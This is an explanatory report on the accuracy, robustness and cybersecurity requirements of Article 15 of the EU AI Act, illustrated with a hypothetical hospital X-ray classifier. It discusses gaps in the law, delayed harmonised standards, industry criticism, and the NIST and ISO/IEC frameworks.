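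Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, through both technical and organisational measures. These may include backup or fail-safe plans. The supplier could feed the complete system images that are noisy, lack file data or have brightness values on the wrong scale, and show that it either still gives the right answer or passes the image to a radiologist.

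"As resilient as possible" is hard to apply when greater resilience reduces overall accuracy. Model B from the comparison of training methods does better than model A on new-scanner images but makes more errors overall at the present mix of scanners. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the phrase as explaining what "appropriate" means for robustness. They add that the Act lets providers balance requirements against one another and accept some remaining risk. On this reading, the supplier may sell model A but should be able to justify the choice. The Act doesn't specify how many extra errors today are acceptable in exchange for fewer errors after a shift.

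The same paragraph requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A classifier with frozen weights falls outside this clause, but its predictions can still change the data it later receives, as happened when staff treated the patients flagged by the pneumonia risk score. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of such systems may still have to address feedback under paragraph 1, because it can reduce accuracy. The supplier of the risk score could record which patients were treated and correct the measured error rate for the effect of treatment. There is no accepted limit on how much feedback is tolerable.

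Under paragraph 5, systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples, attacks that extract confidential information, and "model flaws". For the classifier, suitable evidence would include a log of every change to the training archive, a check that the pretrained network is the one its developer released, and error rates under the strongest known attacks. Certificates could support some of these claims, but nobody has set how many planted images the training must withstand or how large a certified radius must be.

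The Act does not define "model flaws", and the term has no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading it as flaws that let somebody exploit a weakness specific to AI. Their test is whether the weakness would disappear if a system of hand-written rules replaced the model. For example, planted training images would then do no harm, but a stolen administrator password would be just as dangerous.

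Paragraph 5 also mentions only technical solutions, although one of the simplest defences against poisoning, limiting who may add images to an archive, is largely organisational. Deployers must take organisational measures, but the hospital, as deployer, may have no control over the supplier's archive.

A provider can also demonstrate cybersecurity with a certificate under the EU Cybersecurity Act, which counts for the parts of Article 15's cybersecurity requirement that it covers. Under the 2026 amendment, systems that meet the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital components, also satisfy the cybersecurity requirement. The X-ray supplier cannot rely on the Cyber Resilience Act, because it excludes medical devices.

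### Where the law and the research do not match

Nolte and colleagues identify four general difficulties in applying Article 15.

In the AI Act, robustness concerns accidental causes and cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, and the EU Cybersecurity Act includes accidental causes under cybersecurity. The AI Act's wording is stricter for robustness, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", than for cybersecurity, which requires them only to be "resilient". A faint pattern that reverses a diagnosis does the patient the same harm whether it comes from dirt on a detector or from an attacker, but the weaker wording applies to the attack. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the wording may differ because providers have more control over faults than over attackers.

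A second difficulty is that the Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. A system also includes sensors, databases and the software that prepares images. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. Combining them is difficult. The classifier and the filter that keeps out new-scanner images could each pass a separate test, and only a test of the complete system would reveal that files with blank scanner names still get through.

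The role of accuracy is also unclear. The Act leaves the choice of metric to the provider, and robustness is often measured by how far accuracy falls when the inputs change. The choice of metric can therefore make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 test images show pneumonia, and the classifier misses 100 of these and raises 100 false alarms (all figures for the hospital are invented). On noisier copies of the images, it misses 200 and still raises 100 false alarms. Accuracy falls only from 98% to 97%, although the classifier now misses 40% of the pneumonia cases instead of 20%.

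| Metric | Original images | Noisier images |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that are right | 98% | 97% |
| Share of pneumonia cases found | 80% | 60% |

A supplier that reports only the first row can claim that noise hardly matters, even though the second row shows that with noise the classifier misses twice as many sick patients. A standard could prevent such selective reporting by prescribing which metrics to report for each kind of task.

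The Act does not define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle". A lifecycle might begin with the first design or only when the system goes into use. Nolte and colleagues propose that consistency could mean low variance in the error rate over time, but note that some variation is unavoidable and that the acceptable amount depends on context.

Any measure of variance would also need to correct for the number of images checked. If the true error rate stays at 2% and a radiologist labels 200 images a week, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point from chance alone. With 2,000 images a week, it is about 0.3 points. Without the correction, a provider that checks more images would seem to have a more consistent product. Consistency also doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, since one that is wrong on 11% of images every week is perfectly consistent.

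A change in the mix of patients or equipment can raise the overall error rate even when the rate for each type of patient or machine stays the same. This happens as the new scanner, which has the higher error rate, produces a larger share of the images. The supplier might call this consistent performance, while the hospital would see many more errors. Drift monitoring can measure the error rate for each scanner, but somebody still has to decide whether the law refers to those rates or to the overall rate.

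### One harmonised standard so far

The Act leaves many such details to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these from the European standards organisations, reviews the results and cites those it accepts in the Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. Using the standards is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them has to show in some other way that it complies.

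The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work.

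The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It gained legal effect in October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives 14 October as the date from which it applied as a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes its subject as the quality management system of organisations that provide AI. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that it supports Article 17, not Article 15. Because the standard covers how a company organises its work, a provider could follow it and still sell a classifier that errs on 11% of new-scanner images.

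The draft standards closest to Article 15 are prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. Both were still in development in October 2026, with no sign that either has been finished since. Even the finished standards may not supply the missing thresholds, because a general standard has to cover both X-ray software and recruitment tools and can hardly set one error rate for all of them. It is more likely to describe how a provider should choose a rate and test whether its system meets it.

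The high-risk rules will apply on the new dates even if the standards are late again. The Commission had first proposed to make the dates depend on the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but the final law fixes the dates. Companies therefore know when their duties begin but can't be certain how to meet them.

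Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer of a high-risk product can do this only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, it needs an outside assessment.

What Article 15 will mean in practice depends largely on standards, so it matters who writes them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the drafting. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

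### Too strict or too late?

Many companies consider the duties excessive. In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of dozens of European firms, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. EU legislators partly agreed, writing in the amending regulation that delays in standards and national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". They also simplified the documentation for small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies.

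Another complaint is that the Act duplicates existing product law. The legislators reject this as a general claim because the Act covers risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. But they accepted it in particular cases when they moved machinery and allowed limits for other products.

In its 2021 impact assessment, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, the Commission said the rules are there to make "substandard operators" improve. Market pressure may not be enough to do this, because customers cannot always tell when a product is inaccurate. For example, hospitals had widely used the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model before outside researchers found that it performed much worse than Epic had reported.

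*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that other critics, from civil-society groups, urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the law. The exemption for older systems gives them a good argument, because it can last as long as the design stays the same. The new route for machinery also depends on requirements that the Commission has yet to write.

The harm from the delay probably depends on which other laws apply in the meantime. The X-ray classifier still has to pass an assessment as a medical device. Recruitment software must comply with data protection and discrimination law, but there is no comparable check before a company sells it, so the 16-month delay removes more protection in recruitment.

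### The US framework and ISO/IEC 24029

The United States has no equivalent of Article 15 that covers all these sectors. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable" and lists "secure and resilient" separately, a division similar to the Act's. Each organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. An X-ray supplier could use the framework to plan its tests, but following it creates no legal presumption in Europe.

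ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series of standards on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays stable over a defined range of inputs. Part 2 would help a provider produce and document a certificate for Article 15(5), or for small accidental changes under Article 15(4). The provider would still have to choose the range and justify the choice.
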